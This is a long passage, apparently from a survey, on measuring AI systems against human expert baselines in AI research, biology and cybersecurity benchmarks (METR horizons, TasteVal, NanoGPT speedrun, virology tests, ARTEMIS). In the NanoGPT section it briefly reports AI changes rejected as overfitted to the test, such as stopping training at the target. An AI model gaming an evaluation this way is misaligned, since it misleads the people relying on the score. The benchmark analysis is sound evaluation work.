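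Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, which were the skills under test, but had an AI coding agent write and run all the code. The AI systems tested worked through the same agent. The baseline measures people's judgement without requiring them to spend days on programming they would normally delegate.

### Paying for performance over twenty days

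Organisers can keep experts trying for weeks by tying their pay to performance, as they did in a poker match in January 2017. Four professionals played heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They played 120,000 hands in twenty days, or about 1,500 per player per day. The organisers divided $200,000 among the players according to how well each did against the program, an average of $2,500 per player per day. Libratus won by about $1.77 million in chips and finished ahead of all four.

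This arrangement avoided the main weakness of METR's bonuses. The number of hands was fixed, so players couldn't earn more by abandoning a difficult session for an easier one, and every hand could affect their pay until the last day. However, the players were not risking their own money, as they would in a real high-stakes game. The organisers also reduced the role of luck by pairing the players, so that the cards one player held against Libratus were the cards Libratus held against the other.

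The match is less informative about fatigue, because Libratus's developers ran computations overnight to fix weaknesses the players found during the day. If the players' results got worse late in the match, the cause could be tiredness, a stronger opponent or both. An evaluator testing whether experts tire would need to keep the AI system unchanged and compare the experts' performance on early and late days.

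### Cheaper substitutes

The cheapest alternative to timing people is to ask an expert how long a task would take. METR's estimates drew on the length of similar tasks and on informal trial runs that didn't follow the rules for a baseline. According to the HCAST contributor, nobody had completed their task under baseline conditions, so METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both the contributor and the tester were paid more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor vouched for the tester's honesty but distrusted the incentive. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

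METR's bonuses encouraged contractors to finish quickly or quit, while its payments for trial runs rewarded longer times. Measured times can therefore be too short and estimated times too long. Because METR measured times for most of the short tasks and estimated them for most of the long ones, these errors could make AI progress look faster than it was.

The contributor checked this by repeating the original analysis without the estimated tasks and found almost the same trend. One likely reason is that AI systems then rarely solved those tasks, so errors in the estimated lengths hardly affected the results. The contributor warned that this might not hold for more capable systems, and by January 2026 METR was estimating the lengths of most of its long tasks. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis still found stable doubling times, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between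 two people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Kwa and colleagues also checked the annotators' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified and found that METR's contractors took longer than the annotators had estimated, especially on the easiest tasks. For models released in 2024, they calculated a doubling time of about 70 days from the SWE-bench estimates and 143 days from their own tasks. The different tasks may explain part of the gap, but an error that varies with task length can distort a trend.

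Estimates of human time and cost become very wide for work that takes weeks. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI systems reproduce a program without seeing its original code. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $12,000 to $102,000 at 40 hours a week and $150 an hour. *WeirdML time horizons*, an analysis of a machine-learning benchmark, uses language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher would take, and acknowledges that it has no ground truth for checking their answers.

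Evaluators could make their estimates of how long tasks take more trustworthy by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks. If the estimates for the sample were 50% too high on average, they could correct the rest by the same proportion. The sample would have to be random, because tasks that someone has managed to finish are probably easier than the others.

Past projects are a second substitute. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 recorded improvements have made training 33 times faster since May 2024. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour.

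If that rate held throughout, the whole 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours of work, worth about $840,000. An evaluator would rarely pay for that much human work, but here volunteers did it for their own reasons. The hours are much less certain than the speedups. The contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, which a list of successful improvements leaves out. METR itself calls the figure very uncertain.

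Contests are another substitute for hiring experts and cost little more than the prize money. But the organisers choose the tasks and the schedule, and few contests last longer than a couple of days. An evaluator who needs experts to spend a week on an unglamorous or secret problem will still have to hire them.

Experts can also judge a system's work instead of doing the task themselves, which takes far less of their time. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none useful, according to Newsroom America. To compare the models with people, METR would also need to know how many evaluations designed by human experts its researchers would find useful under the same conditions.

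## Comparing people and systems on equal budgets

To claim that a system performs "above human" level, an evaluator also needs a common unit for the resources each side used. People and AI systems use such different resources that their budgets can be equal in one unit and very unequal in another.

Suppose an engineer earns $150 an hour and solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time in an eight-hour day. An AI system needs half an hour and $12 per attempt, but only 5% of its attempts succeed.

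| Matched on | Attempts the system gets | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1 | 5% |
| Clock time | 16 | 56% |
| Money | 100 | 99% |

The engineer is far ahead on equal attempts, slightly ahead on equal clock time and far behind on equal money. (The figures assume that attempts succeed independently and that an automatic check finds the successful one.)

Evaluators can also match working time or experimental compute. Working time leaves out nights, breaks and hours spent waiting for results, but it has no natural counterpart for a system that never stops. Experimental compute, the processor time that experiments use, is often scarce in AI research, and evaluators can give people and systems exactly the same amount.

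Whatever the unit, an evaluator can fix the budget and compare scores, or fix a score and compare the budget each side needed to reach it. In a note on these metrics, METR (2026) points out that a score at a fixed budget is enough if scores soon level off, but is much less informative if they are still rising when the budget runs out.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can understate recent progress. They recommend comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one condition were told whether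 each answer was right. A human baseline for that condition would need the same budget and the same feedback.

### How TasteVal matches people and systems

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, gives people and systems the same amount of compute for experiments. It has eight tasks in AI research, including choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so they don't end up in training data, but they published one task they had decided not to use.

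In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error on new text. All nine languages count equally, although the pool contains over 100 times as much Mandarin as Zulu. The researcher must decide which pages to discard and how often to repeat the scarce ones.

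The person or model being tested directs the experiments, while an AI coding agent called the Coder carries them out on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The Coder always uses Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether a person or a system is giving the instructions. Other AI models reject experiment descriptions that contain code or are too vague to carry out. They also reject reports in which the Coder gives research advice.

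A run ends after 40 hours of H100 use or 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the H100 is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so reading and thinking use none of it. No human runs and only 1.3% of model runs reached the 120-hour limit.

At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task after their 4 to 16 hours of paid reading, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with each system's average over six runs per task, which favours the people, as on PaperBench.

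The set-up may also have slowed people down. The experts had 5.6 descriptions rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, usually because they were too vague. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 H100-hours than in the first 10, which suggests they were learning what the Coder needed. Rejected descriptions used no H100 time, so they probably had little effect on the compute comparison, but rewriting them took paid hours and made the human runs more expensive.

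### The compute and performance multipliers

The compute multiplier fixes a score and compares the compute needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's H100-hours to reach score s ÷ system's H100-hours to reach score s

Here s is the lower of the two runs' final scores, and the run that finished with that score counts as having used its whole budget. With a budget of 40 hours, if the expert finishes at a score that the system reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. If the system finishes at a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25x.

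Jaffe and Sherburn combine results across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average to 1x. Each run has one processor and performs one experiment at a time, so a 2x multiplier means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, rather than with half as many processors.

The performance multiplier fixes the budget at 40 H100-hours and compares final scores. It first rescales each score y:

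rescaled score = (y − y_naive) / (y_expert − y_naive)

A deliberately weak submission, y_naive, then scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. For each task t, v_t is the average rescaled score over the system's runs, counting anything below zero as zero. The multiplier for T tasks is:

performance multiplier = (v₁ · v₂ · … · v_T)^(1/T)

Each v_t has a minimum of 0.01, because a single zero would otherwise make the whole product zero.

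| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
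| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above the human bar. It refused one of the eight tasks, but when every model and the experts are scored on the other seven, its compute multiplier is almost the same, at 2.25x.

The system's lead looks large when measured in compute but small when measured in performance, because progress slows late in a run. A system can reach the expert's final score in half the time and then gain only a little more in the remaining hours. The choice of multiplier also changes how fast models appear to improve. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

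The budgets were not equal in money. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, about 32 times as much. These figures include AI charges, H100 time at $2.50 an hour and, for the experts, salary at $119 an hour. The 40 H100-hours that TasteVal equalises cost $100, which is about a third of the system's cost and 1% of the expert's.

Jaffe and Sherburn think that systems could do much better if they spent as much as the experts. They tested a modest version of this by making Opus 5 think longer between experiments. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

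### What TasteVal's conditions leave out

TasteVal gives researchers a fast, reliable score after each submission, which real research often lacks. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method and all validation scores. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. Neither drop was statistically significant with only four tasks.

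These lower figures still compare the models with experts who had seen their own scores. The experts might also have done worse without that feedback, so the figures are a lower bound on how the models would compare under equal conditions. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted the final score poorly.

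Separating the researcher from the Coder may also be a problem. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80x, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84x it had with the separate Coder, and its runs cost about half as much. Jaffe and Sherburn do not report a similar check for people, and some people might do better if they could read the code or write it themselves.

The tasks need only one processor, involve no coordination with other researchers and start from a problem that somebody else has chosen. They also seem to reward combining known methods skilfully more than inventing new ones. An AI model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so the lack of novelty may partly reflect the tasks and the 40-hour limit. The strongest experts showed better judgement about which gains were real.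 They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

### Measuring systems beyond the best human score

The compute multiplier doesn't measure improvement above the expert's best score. Suppose two systems both reach that score after 20 hours, then one stops improving while the other goes on to double its score. Both get a multiplier of 2x because the human curve contains no higher score. Similarly, all runs that end below the expert's first submission on a task get the same multiplier for that task.

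Jaffe and Sherburn extend the scale by adding GPT-4 and Opus 5 as reference points alongside the experts. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, treating the experts as if they had been released with Opus 4.8. They then convert the results into human units using models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring references.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one such model scores 0.8x against the experts and 0.5x against Opus 5. Opus 5 is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as efficient as the experts. If a newer model scores 1.5x against Opus 5, it scores 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4x against the experts.

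The 2.30x for Opus 5.5 comes from this kind of chain, so it is not simply the result of a direct comparison with people. The method assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score, although that ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks. Comparing every model directly with the experts barely changes the recent doubling time, but any single multiplier is less certain than the trend.

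For these chains, the human reference on each task is the time of whichever expert reached each score fastest. It can combine one expert's quick start with another's strong finish, so it is a kind of pooled team. Adding AI systems as references extends the scale without new human tests, but each link moves the result further from anything people have done.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR instead compares people and systems given the same amount of money. In July 2026 it proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a system's improvement on a problem equals what people would achieve for the same money. The system achieves more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

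An evaluator finds the horizon by plotting improvement against cost for people and for the system, then seeing where the curves cross. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, using its estimate that each 1% speedup takes 16 hours of labour, which costs $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of labour would produce a speedup of about 4%.

The $2,500 figure is rougher than the agreement between METR's two methods suggests, because the methods are not independent. The two contributors METR interviewed remembered spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model estimated only 10 hours per 1% from the code. METR then multiplied the AI estimates by 1.58 to calibrate them to the contributors' accounts.

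METR started six AI models from the speedrun's 78th record, set in March 2026. Each could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days on AI charges and experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of about $3,300 and GPT-5.5 about $2,300. People would have gained about 1.3% for $3,300. Opus 4.8 finished with a gain of about 1.5%, well short of the 4% that people would have gained with $10,000 of labour.

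Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with horizons of zero. The speedrun's maintainer also reviewed the main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and rejected some as too closely fitted to the test, such as one that stopped training when the model first reached its target. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but the headline horizons are based on the full speedups.

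The horizons also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress:

| Assumed labour cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by more than 27 and reverses the order of the two models. The wage matters as much as the hours. At $50 an hour, the lower rate that METR paid developers in its second productivity experiment, 16 hours would cost $800 and both horizons would be very short.

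The agents' costs were probably too high. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of spending on most runs, and METR thinks its agents used their processors inefficiently. A better set-up would move the agents' curves to the left, but METR expects this to have little effect on the horizons, because the curves had largely flattened and the crossing point depends mostly on their height.

The Decoder pointed out that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came later still. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier is 2.7 times Opus 4.8's, so the newest models would probably do better on the speedrun than the models METR tested.

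### Community work in place of a large team

The speedrun also provides a human curve that would be very expensive to commission. METR estimates that the speedrun's 38 contributors spent about 1,650 hours on the 82 records, which would cost about $250,000 at $150 an hour. One person working full time would need about 41 weeks to put in those hours, and a hired team of four would need about ten weeks even if it divided the work perfectly.

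The estimate is well below the 5,600 hours that the recent rate would imply, because early contributors could adopt techniques other researchers had already developed, at a cost of only about $200 per 1%.

To use such a record as a baseline, an evaluator starts a system from an earlier version of the project and works out how much human labour it took to achieve the same improvement as the system. On this measure, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each did the equivalent of one or two human contributions.

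The starting version has to be recent enough that the system hasn't learned the later solutions in training. METR discarded runs from the 12th record because Claude models could name later improvements, and one wrote that it was applying "known speedrun improvements". But a very recent version may already include the easy gains that AI can find. At least one record before the 78th was AI-generated.

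Reconstructed hours also miss some of the work. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas. METR did not assign these hours to any record, and adding them would raise the total by 30%. The total also leaves out the original research behind imported ideas and the work of people who never set a record. METR is somewhat reassured that ten contributors produced 90% of the speedup.

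Community contributors resemble an interacting team in that each builds on published records. But they chose when to take part and had two years for ideas to develop. A team hired for ten weeks might achieve less in the same number of hours, or more if its members divided the work better.

### When the curves no longer cross

An expenditure horizon exists only if returns on spending fall faster for the system than for people, as they did for the early agents on RE-Bench and PaperBench. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), a short note by a METR researcher, argues that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. On that view, spending on agents buys cheap progress at first but soon stops producing more, and people take over from there.

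If a system beats people at every budget, the two curves never cross. Jaffe and Sherburn report this on four TasteVal tasks, where Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the best human for less money, so its horizon is undefined within the budgets they observed. Even when the curves do cross, the measure is unstable if they are nearly parallel, because a small error in either one can move the crossing a long way.

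METR suggests dividing the human cost of reaching a given score by the system's cost of reaching it, a ratio that still works after the curves separate. TasteVal's compute multiplier is the same kind of ratio, measured in H100-hours instead of money. If an average Opus 5.5 run only just matched the best expert, the ratio in dollars would be about 32.

This ratio can still only be calculated for scores that people have reached. For higher scores, an evaluator has to find stronger people, pay for longer human attempts or compare systems with each other. METR also proposes describing a system's returns directly, for example as the dollars it needs for each further 1% gain, which doesn't require a human baseline.

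### Matching on money or on time

METR prefers to match on money because an AI company deciding between researchers and agents has to pay for both, along with their experiments. Matching on money also accounts for a company's ability to run many copies of a system at once, which matching on clock time alone ignores. On TasteVal, $9,123 buys either one expert or 32 runs of Opus 5.5, and a larger sum buys either a team of experts or hundreds of runs.

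Money is a less stable unit than time. TasteVal used an hourly rate of $119, METR's NanoGPT study used $150, and METR's second developer experiment used $50. System costs can change even faster. In preliminary TasteVal experiments, a small software change that reused earlier text more efficiently cut the charges for the model under test to about a fifth without affecting its performance. A score at a given cost can therefore go out of date even when the system and the experts stay the same.

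Evidence on how agents' costs compare with wages is mixed, partly because much of it is old. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of equivalent human work. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour, while agents cost between $0.40 and $40 at their most economical task lengths. Agents' costs rose steeply near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full time horizon.

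Agents also fail half the time at these limits. If GPT-5 costs $240 per attempt at a two-hour task and half of independent attempts succeed, each success costs $480 on average, twice the engineer's wages for two hours. Ord warned that the chart's prices for OpenAI models were estimates and might be several times too high, which could remove the difference.

The TasteVal costs are newer and strongly suggest the opposite, though they come from tasks with quick and reliable scoring. Other recent figures show that costs can differ widely between models with similar scores. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. At $150 an hour, $89.90 would pay for only 36 minutes of an engineer's time, but the study did not compare the agents' costs with human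 wages. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific research, also found large differences in cost between set-ups with similar scores. Its best result cost about $1,550 per run.

The bill for running an agent also excludes the time people spend waiting for it to finish. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) values that time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and finds that waiting makes up most of the total cost of the agents it tested. This assumes that people do nothing else while they wait. A typical model run on TasteVal takes 48 hours, so paying someone at that wage to wait the whole time would add about $1,600. Opus 5.5 would then cost around $1,900 per run, still about a fifth of the human cost.

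The cost of checking an agent's work can be a more serious omission. A company that uses an agent's code may have to pay an engineer to review it and fix the mistakes. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that METR discusses, includes expert review and rework in its estimates of time and cost. NanoGPT agents would also look more expensive if their budgets included the 40 reruns of each claimed improvement and the maintainer's review. Human work needs checking too, so a fair comparison would include these costs for both.

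## Team and extended baselines in biology and cybersecurity tests

The best-documented team scores and long human attempts come from mathematics, programming and AI research. In biology and cybersecurity, evaluators still mostly compare AI systems with people who worked alone, usually for hours rather than days. But some have set baselines above the average expert by using a high percentile, a panel's most common answer or the fastest of many teams.

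### Virologists tested in their own specialties

Several developers use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test has 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. SecureBio tested 36 virologists individually on questions matched to their specialties, and they averaged 22.1%.

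Matching questions to virologists with suitable expertise makes this average a harder baseline to beat than one virologist's score on the whole test would be. It estimates how a large department would score if it sent each question to one suitable member and nobody checked the answer.

OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in 2025, already double the experts' average. Anthropic reports 59% for Claude Opus 5 and 45% for the weaker Sonnet 5 in its 2026 system card for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct.

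The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap look large. If each question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the expert gets the whole question right with probability q^6. A score of 22.1% then corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and Opus 5's 59% corresponds to about 92%.

Under the same assumptions, a small panel would do much better than its members. If three such experts voted on each statement, the majority would be right 87% of the time, and the panel would get 44% of whole questions right, the same as o3. Five experts would get 62%, slightly more than Opus 5. Real virologists share some mistakes, so an actual panel would gain less from voting. Even so, a system could score far above individual specialists and still be no better than the majority vote of a few of them.

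Developers also reuse the 22.1% expert score for different sets of questions. OpenAI used 350 questions for GPT-5.5 and 322 for Astra, while Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 279, of which 172 need images. The report lists an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions, so leaving out the image questions seems to make little difference to the human score.

### Four expert bars at OpenAI

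OpenAI uses the virology test and three others, each with its own expert baseline, to judge whether a model could help novices create known biological threats.

| Test | Experts | Bar | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (322 questions) | 36 virologists | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols (108 questions) | 19 PhD scientists | 54%, the 80th percentile | 41.4% | 45.4% |
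| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | Number not given | 80%, the consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4%, the 80th percentile | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For the virology test, OpenAI estimated the 80th percentile by rounding up the 78th-percentile score of 30.8%. The bar for unpublished protocols is less certain because it comes from only 12 people. The 80th percentile of 12 scores is close to the third-best score. If the 12 were a random sample of such scientists, the third-best score would fall on average at the 77th percentile of all such scientists, with a 90% chance of falling between the 56th and the 93rd.

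OpenAI doesn't state how long any of these experts had or what they could consult, so readers can't tell whether 54% represents a scientist answering from memory or one with several hours and reference material. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard requires both details even for partial credit.

The labels have also changed. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the 54% a "consensus expert baseline" and the virologists' 22.1% a median. In the Astra card, the 54% is an 80th percentile and the 22.1% is a mean. The later label for the 54% is more plausible because the questions are open-ended, and to find the most common answer, someone would have had to decide which written answers meant the same thing. GPT-5.5 and Astra both scored below 54%, so the verdict is the same under either label, but the label determines whether the 54% represents a strong individual or a group.

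### From average to consensus

On the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, OpenAI scores the experts' most common answer to each question. That answer was right on 48 of the 60 questions, or 80%. This score doesn't measure how well a typical expert did.

An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Ten experts answer ten questions. On six of the questions, six experts choose the right answer. On the other four, two experts are right and five choose the same wrong answer. The average expert scores 44%, but the consensus scores 60% because the most common answer is right on the first six questions and wrong on the rest. If only three of the ten questions were the easier kind, the average would be 32% and the consensus 30%.

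A system can beat the experts' average score by knowing the same things they do but making fewer mistakes. Voting already removes most individual slips, so a system that beats a high consensus score must usually answer some questions correctly that the group got wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro answered 49 questions correctly (81.67%), one more than the consensus, which is too small a lead to show that it knew more than the panel.

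Refusals make Astra's result harder to interpret. Its 63.3% is equivalent to 38 correct answers, and counting refusals as correct raises that to 54, which implies about 16 refused questions. It answered 86% of the other 44 correctly. If the refused questions were no harder, Astra's knowledge is somewhat above the consensus. OpenAI thinks the test may be saturated and is considering retiring it.

OpenAI uses four tests of biological design and prediction to assess the more serious possibility that a model could help experts create novel threats. It reports no human scores on any of them. Instead, it consulted experts about where to set the thresholds, surveying 14 outside specialists for three of the tests. Astra fell short of all four thresholds. Such thresholds reflect what experts consider worrying rather than how well experts perform, and they are easier to change than a measured score.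 On a protein-binding test that OpenAI has now retired, the GPT-5.5 card proposed 50% as the level of concern, while the Astra card gives the past threshold as 30%, citing a survey of 20 experts.

### Ranking a system among recruited specialists

Anthropic has human scores for one design task. Since 2018, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Participants receive measurements for a set of RNA sequences without being told what the measurements represent, then predict the values for other sequences and design new ones that should score highly. The task itself is not hazardous, but Anthropic treats it as an early indicator of whether a model could help design novel biological weapons.

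Dyno told participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The models had two hours of computing-tool time and a graphics processor, and Anthropic ran each one eight times. It compared each model's average score with two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the top human score. According to *Dyno Therapeutics*, a summary of the task, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview passed the 75th percentile on both parts and the 90th on prediction, but did not beat the top human score on either.

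Opus 5 also passed the 75th percentile on both parts. Anthropic describes it as "matching top US labor-market performers", which is a stronger claim than that threshold supports, because about 14 of the 57 people scored above it. One of Opus 5's eight runs beat the top person at predicting the values of the best sequences. But Anthropic had set no threshold for that measure, and the best of eight runs is a more generous score than the average it used elsewhere.

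The people in this comparison are also a poor match for the threat. Anthropic says its biological tests measured whether Opus 5 could produce work "comparable to a top-tier research team or specialized laboratory", but the only human scores on its design tasks come from people who had one afternoon each. Anthropic also ran a version in which models had 24 hours of tool time and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. It did not compare those results with people because the participants had no earlier attempts to learn from.

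Longer tests can change the ranking of systems, so the missing human score matters. On the two-hour task, Opus 5 did about as well as the stronger Claude Mythos 5, or slightly better. Anthropic then asked both models to plan a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a budget of $10,000 and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One Opus 5 run delivered 17 unranked designs, and the other got stuck checking its own work and delivered none. Three runs are too few to measure the difference, but they suggest that a two-hour test can miss failures that appear in a 24-hour one.

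Outside hazardous subjects, Anthropic has used a pooled panel of experts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that up to five experts tried each problem. At least one expert solved each of 76 problems, and none solved the other 23. Mythos Preview made five attempts at each problem. On the 76, it usually succeeded either every time or never, but on the 23, its successes typically came in only one or two of the five attempts. Whether it beat the panel on those 23 depends on whether one success in five attempts counts as solving a problem, just as one expert's success counted for the panel.

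Human contests also provide baselines for harmless design work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that 3.7% of human entries worked in a competition to design proteins that bind to a particular target, while Anthropic reports 40% for Mythos Preview. The human entrants and the model may have had very different budgets. Anthropic allowed up to 12,500 H100-hours in one set-up and 2,500 per target in another, which would cost about $31,000 and $6,000 at TasteVal's price of $2.50 an hour.

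### Cybench and the fastest human team

Cybersecurity has a ready supply of human teams because hackers compete in capture-the-flag contests, where they break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 professional-level challenges from four such competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It measures a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the fastest human team took, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

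A contest's first-solve time is both a team baseline and a top-performer baseline, and both features make it hard to convert into ordinary working time. The fastest time tends to fall as more teams enter, so a well-attended contest makes the same challenge look easier. If teams' solving times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours, the fastest of ten teams takes two hours on average and the fastest of 100 takes 12 minutes. Teams also choose which challenges to attempt first, so a first solve after a day may include many hours in which nobody was working on that challenge. Contest time also doesn't measure how many person-hours a team spent on the solution.

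The fastest team's solving time worked well for ranking challenges in 2024. Without hints about the intermediate steps, none of the eight models tested solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. However, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) cautions that difficulty labels based on human solving times do not always reflect how AI models perform.

Challenges of this kind are largely too easy for newer systems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, allowed 12 attempts per problem, saturated the company's own set of professional-level contest problems, so it didn't run the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on them. The human times on Cybench are also the best of many attempts, but those attempts were made by different teams under contest pressure.

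### Ten professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic target, a university network of about 8,000 machines. They recruited ten penetration testers, people who look for security weaknesses with the owner's permission, to examine it. Six existing AI agents also examined the network, as did ARTEMIS, a scaffold Lin and colleagues built that lets one model supervise several others.

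The professionals worked alone. Each had access for four days, and Lin and colleagues asked them to work at least ten hours in that time. Each received a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour. The professionals submitted their findings as they went, and they used the same standard virtual machine with security-testing software as the AI agents. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

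Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. These are the leading scores, together with ARTEMIS's other configuration:

| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 85.8 |
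| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 53.2 |

ARTEMIS's high ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. Its mixed configuration would also come second on severity alone, and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. The winner had the advantage of having done a lot of preparation before receiving the virtual machine. Elicitation also affected the results, since GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, and none when it ran in CyAgent, another scaffold.

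ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but the ten together found 49 different vulnerabilities, more than five times as many as ARTEMIS and nearly four times as many as either of the two most productive individuals. Most of the vulnerabilities were found by only one or two people. On a large network, people search in different places, so each additional person finds something new. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition, by contrast, the teams mostly failed on the same problems.

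The ten people's combined findings took about 100 hours, so a fair comparison would give ARTEMIS a similar budget. Lin and colleagues evaluated each configuration only once, so their results don't show how many new vulnerabilities nine more runs would have found, or what ten people could do as a team. The professionals made about 69 valid reports of the 49 vulnerabilities, so a team would waste less effort on duplicates.

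Even the comparison between ARTEMIS and individual professionals matched only clock time. ARTEMIS averaged nearly three models working in parallel at each step, and eight at its peak, whereas each professional followed one lead at a time. In that respect, the study compared a small automated team with individuals.

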